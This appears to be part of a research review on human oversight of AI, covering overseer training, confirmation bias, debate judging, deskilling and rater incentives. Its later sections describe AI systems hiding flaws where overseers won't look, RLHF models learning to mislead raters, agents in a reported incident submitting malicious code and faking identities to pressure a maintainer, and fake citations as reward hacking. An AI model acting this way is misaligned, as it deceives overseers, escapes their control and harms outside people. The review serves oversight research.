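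*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigated why onboarding had failed on the multiple-choice questions. The language models failed in patterns that people could learn, but the automatic methods for finding these patterns may not have worked well enough. The study also measured success by whether people knew when to use or avoid the AI. By this measure, teaching helped on a task where it hadn't improved the team's accuracy.

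Knowing that an AI is likely to be wrong doesn't always lead to a correct answer. Suppose training helps someone spot ten more questions that an AI got wrong, but they can answer only three of them. The team gains at most three correct answers, though it could gain all ten if the person could pass the questions to a specialist. Recognising errors is worth more when an overseer's job is to stop risky actions, because they may not need to know the right answer.

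What people learn about one AI's weaknesses may not apply to another. Someone who has learned to distrust a system on night-time images will keep overruling it after an update has fixed the problem. Mozannar and colleagues tested people with the same AI they had learned about, so their results don't show how much of that learning a model update would undo. An organisation should expect to repeat onboarding whenever it changes systems.

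### Resisting a confident answer

Many oversight methods rely on people checking an AI's claims against other sources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people do this when they already know the AI's answer. They recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants did the following:

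1. They said how likely each of two answers was to be correct.
2. They read the answer given by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right, and updated their estimates.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final estimates.

Half of the participants also saw research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer. The suggestions made no significant difference, as participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them. Even after doing research, neither group did better than if it had accepted every answer, since GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

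Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Their comments suggest that this was because many found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as evidence that it was right.

A researcher who finds no contradiction can reasonably become slightly more confident in an AI's answer. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and the researcher catches 30% of its errors and never doubts a correct answer. If the researcher finds nothing wrong, the probability that the AI is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. On wrong answers, the researcher's confidence rises to 81% in 70% of cases and falls to zero in the other 30%, for an average of 57%. A well-calibrated researcher's average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall, but the participants' rose. However, GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and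 some of these may have been unusually misleading.

The research helped people somewhat to distinguish good answers from bad ones, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. But the suggested questions were poor. Experts thought only 39% of those for the wrong answers would help a non-expert find the error. Better guidance, or overseers who know the subject, might improve the results.

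Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and a language model did better together than either did alone. On factual questions, people were most accurate when they sent the model no messages. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy improves joint performance, but it isn't a skill at finding the model's errors, and it will help less as AI systems come to know more of what people know.

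### Does general training about AI help?

Doctors can be misled by AI errors even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors completed a 20-hour course on AI, then diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Those shown suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those shown error-free suggestions. The course was relevant to the task, as the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), lists its topics as the abilities of language models, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

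This shows that the course didn't make doctors immune to errors, but it may still have helped. All the doctors took it, so the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

Long experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

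| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost no difference between these groups. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so an organisation can't rely on experience alone.

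Shorter lessons have not been shown to affect performance much. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people used an AI assistant to help them rank items by usefulness for survival. A lesson in AI literacy did not significantly change the accuracy of their final rankings. People who started with better rankings got better advice, while the AI repeated some of the other people's mistakes back to them. People who start with worse rankings may need to question their own first answer as much as the AI's.

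People can also feel better informed without becoming better overseers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, possibly because both had learned about its limitations. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that several interventions had no effect on appropriate reliance or made it worse.

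### Training people to judge AI debates

Debate may help people resist a false answer by showing them the case against it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and non-expert judges decided which was true. About half of the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

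Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one side had no significant effect (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase could easily have been due to chance. Panels whose members' votes had different weights improved the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

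These results are about the format rather than training judges. Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment couldn't show whether judges improve with practice. There doesn't yet seem to be a randomised trial of training people to judge AI debates.

Such a trial could train a random half of the judges on debates with known answers, then test everyone several weeks later on debates between different AI models. It should also compare the judges' accuracy with that of an AI that gives its own best answer. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the single AI had to argue for the false statement half the time, which made it easier to outperform. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than seeing a leading model's own answer and argument did. A trained judge who can't beat that standard may have learned to follow debates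 without becoming a more useful overseer.

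## What if the AI does not share the overseer's goal?

Most of the arguments so far for choosing an overseer by something other than solo skill assume that the person and the AI share a goal, as they do in team theory and assistance games. The warehouse robot, for example, asks about hazards because it aims to prevent accidents. If it aimed to complete every retrieval, it would never ask, and an operator who took its silence to mean a retrieval was safe would let every hazardous one go ahead.

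### Algorithms that learn from ratings and AI systems with their own aims

An algorithm that only updates on ratings has no goal that could conflict with the rater's. For example, the rule by Barnett and colleagues estimates reward weights from raters' answers, and its developers decide how to use the estimates. If the developers want what the raters want, their goal can be treated as a shared one. In that case, a rater whose mistakes show how close two options are is simply a good source of information.

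If the AI has aims of its own and can choose what the overseer sees, the developers' goal can't substitute for a goal that the AI and the overseer share. The AI can then use whatever it knows about the overseer's habits to get bad work approved.

Suppose a program has four parts, one of which contains a flaw. An AI that shares the overseer's goal checks the two parts that the overseer is least likely to check. An AI with other goals puts the flaw in the part that the overseer is least likely to check. The table shows how often someone finds the flaw.

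| Overseer | Alone, flaw in a random part | With an AI that shares the goal | With an AI that hides the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks parts 1 and 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks two parts at random | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Checks three parts at random | 75% | 88% | 75% |

The predictable overseer is the best partner for an AI that shares the goal, because the AI can cover exactly the parts the overseer doesn't check. A hostile AI can hide the flaw in those same parts, so this overseer is useless against it. The overseer who checks three parts performs best alone and does best against the hostile AI. An organisation that doesn't know which kind of AI it has should choose the predictable overseer over the one who checks three parts only if the chance of a hostile AI is below one in seven.

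Solo skill is therefore useful again as a check, but only if the AI can't predict how the overseer will use it. The first two overseers would get the same score on an ordinary solo test.

### Training on approval

A language model trained on human feedback can mislead raters even if nobody intended it to and it has no aims of its own. Training rewards outputs that raters approve, so a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a correct one.

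Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers paid the judges more for correct judgements.

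| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

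Training barely improved the models' correctness, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The raters put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs.

The programming task shows how an overseer's habits become a weakness. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). After training, the model produced wrong programs that passed every test the raters wrote. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests.

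When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. An automated detection method had been almost perfect at spotting flaws from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it was little better than chance on the model trained with the flawed reward.

The models were much weaker than today's, and the raters had little time. The study also didn't compare raters of different skill, so it can't show whether those with more solo skill are harder to mislead.

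Raters can also reward a model for agreeing with the user. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models less truthful. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that more oversight could make this problem worse if each round of human input adds pressure to agree.

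### Working out what the rater believed

Developers can sometimes learn from a misled rater if they know what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that doesn't account for this mistake learns to put the hand in front of the ball, but one that is given the raters' beliefs learns that they value grasping.

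In Lang and Forré's model, a rater gives a value to each feature of the AI's behaviour, then adds up the values of the features they believe are present to get the rating. For example, a rater might value working code at 5 and a security vulnerability at −8.

| Program | What it contains | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working code | Working code | 5 |
| 2 | Working code, hidden vulnerability | Working code | 5 |
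| 3 | Working code, obvious vulnerability | Working code, vulnerability | −3 |

If an algorithm is given only the first two programs and treats the ratings as accurate, it infers that vulnerabilities do no harm. With all three programs, its best fit values a vulnerability at −4, half the true harm. An algorithm that is told the rater overlooked the vulnerability in program 2 infers the true value, −8. Without program 3, however, the ratings would give this algorithm no information about vulnerabilities and would be consistent even with a rater who likes them.

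More generally, Lang and Forré prove that an algorithm can recover the rater's values if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed were present in the examples. The rater can therefore misjudge some examples without preventing this, as long as the algorithm has an accurate model of what they believed.

That knowledge is hard to get. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea. It also helps only with an algorithm that learns from ratings. An AI with aims of its own could use the same model of the rater's beliefs to find flaws that the rater would miss.

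### Agents that deceive people

AI agents have already tried to deceive people who were in a position to stop them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes cybersecurity tests that the institute ran in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and, without being told to deceive anyone, created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer rejected the code.

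AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and errors in the instructions made some tasks look impossible within the intended scope. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. These few events show that an organisation can't assume that an AI shares its overseers' goals, but not how common this behaviour is under other conditions.

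Asking the AI doesn't settle the matter either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the tests in simulation. The model responsible for most of the incidents often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

### Can an AI talk an overseer round?

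Overseers who discuss a decision with an AI also have to resist persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, the persuader tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy. Elite debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about something else. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching with the same AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

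The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Knowing more about the issue protected people only to a limited extent. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points with more knowledgeable people, compared with 7.0 points with less knowledgeable ones.

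Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect an overseer who approves an action as soon as the conversation ends.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could persuade their auditors, but they didn't test overseers. Policy opinions also differ from judgements about code safety, which an overseer can often check. An organisation could limit the length and speed of an AI's messages to its overseers, but an AI limited in this way was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

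### Raters who want different things

Raters and the people an AI serves can also have different goals. In an assistance game, the human who acts is the one whose reward the AI tries to maximize. But a rater usually judges outputs meant for other people, so someone who reveals their own values very clearly may still be a poor guide to anyone else's.

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a chatbot's users value detailed responses, and the true average is 1 on some scale. Rater G values detail at 0.4 and answers consistently, with an error variance of 1 per answer. Rater H values it at 0.9 but answers less consistently, with a variance of 4. The expected squared error of an estimate based on n answers from one rater is the squared difference between that rater's value and the users' average, plus the rater's variance divided by n.

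| Number of answers | Error with G | Error with H |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

G is better for the first eight answers, and H is better from the ninth. The error from G's answers never falls below 0.36, however many G gives. A test of how much raters reveal about their own values would always favour G, so the developer also has to compare raters' values with those of users. Modelling raters' beliefs wouldn't solve this, because Lang and Forré's method infers the values of whoever gives the feedback.

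### Raters who work for their pay

Pay can give raters a goal that neither the developer nor the users share. Suppose a rater can glance at an answer for one minute and be right 70% of the time, or check it for ten minutes and be right 95% of the time. At $1 per verdict, glancing earns $60 an hour and checking earns $6. If the developer instead pays $1 only for correct verdicts and deducts money for wrong ones, checking earns the rater more once the deduction exceeds about $2. But the developer can apply this rule only to items with known answers.

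A model trained on hasty judgments can learn to produce work that looks good only at a glance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references. Raters cannot tell an answer with invented references from a well-sourced one unless they check the references, and preference collection leaves out this laborious step.

Paying for agreement causes a different problem, because it discourages raters from reporting what the others have missed, which is often their most valuable contribution. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that a claim is false but expects 70% of the other raters to call it true. If the rater earns $1 for matching another rater chosen at random, an honest answer earns 30 cents on average and a dishonest one earns 70 cents.

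Even bonuses for accuracy can distort what raters report. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a fully confident correct verdict, $1 for a fully confident wrong one, and $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. The researchers chose these payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. A developer who wants to weight verdicts by confidence would need a different payment scheme.

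### Losing solo skill

Solo skill can serve as a check only if overseers keep it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for detecting polyps. A computer switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after they started using it, that rate fell to 22.4% in examinations without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

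The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI, but it didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

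A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjusting for differences between patients, but some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

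Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Overseers who work with an AI every day are more like the Polish doctors, so an organisation that relies on their ability to work without the AI should keep testing that ability.

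### Mixed panels

An organisation can combine overseers who have different weaknesses and let any of them stop an output. Suppose three raters each miss 48% of wrong programs, about the rate that Wen and colleagues found after training. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same wrong program only 11% of the time. If they all write the same simple tests, the panel may do little better than one rater. Letting any rater stop an output also blocks more good work. If each rater independently rejects 10% of correct programs, the panel rejects 27%.

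Research on panel composition supports combining people who make different errors, but mostly when nobody is exploiting those errors. Wen and colleagues found that 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the AI was trained, so adding more overseers may not be enough. A direct test would compare how uniform and mixed panels judge the same misleading outputs.

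### Separate roles for informing and checking

Another option is to choose some people for how much the AI can learn from them and others for how well they judge alone. The second group would decide whether to release or stop something, but their verdicts would never be used in training. Training then could not directly reward the AI for getting past them.

The separation isn't enough by itself. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model misled raters who hadn't supplied its training reward, which came from other people's judgements for the questions and from automated tests for the programs. This happened because the raters had weaknesses similar to those of the people and tests that supplied the reward. Checkers therefore also need different methods, such as more time or more thorough tests. The programming benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem, which exposed wrong programs that had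 passed all the tests the raters wrote.

The software maintainer in AISI's incident was also an independent checker who worked outside the test and had no part in training the agent. But this is a single case, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

### Minimum solo standards

An organisation could also require every overseer to reach a minimum level of solo skill, then use marginal contribution to choose among those who pass. This would still exclude some people who would be excellent partners for an AI that shares their goal. The minimum should therefore be higher for people who approve or stop dangerous actions than for raters whose answers the developer can check later.

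Colonoscopy already has such a standard. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of examinations prevent more cancers, and Budzyń and colleagues say about a quarter of doctors fall below the recommended minimum rate. Doctors have to be tested without the AI. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it, so testing them with the AI would have overstated what they could do alone.

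There is only indirect evidence that requiring overseers to meet a minimum standard of solo skill protects against misleading AI. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but experience isn't the same as measured skill. To test a minimum standard, researchers would have to measure people's solo skill first, then test them on outputs from an AI trained to win their approval.
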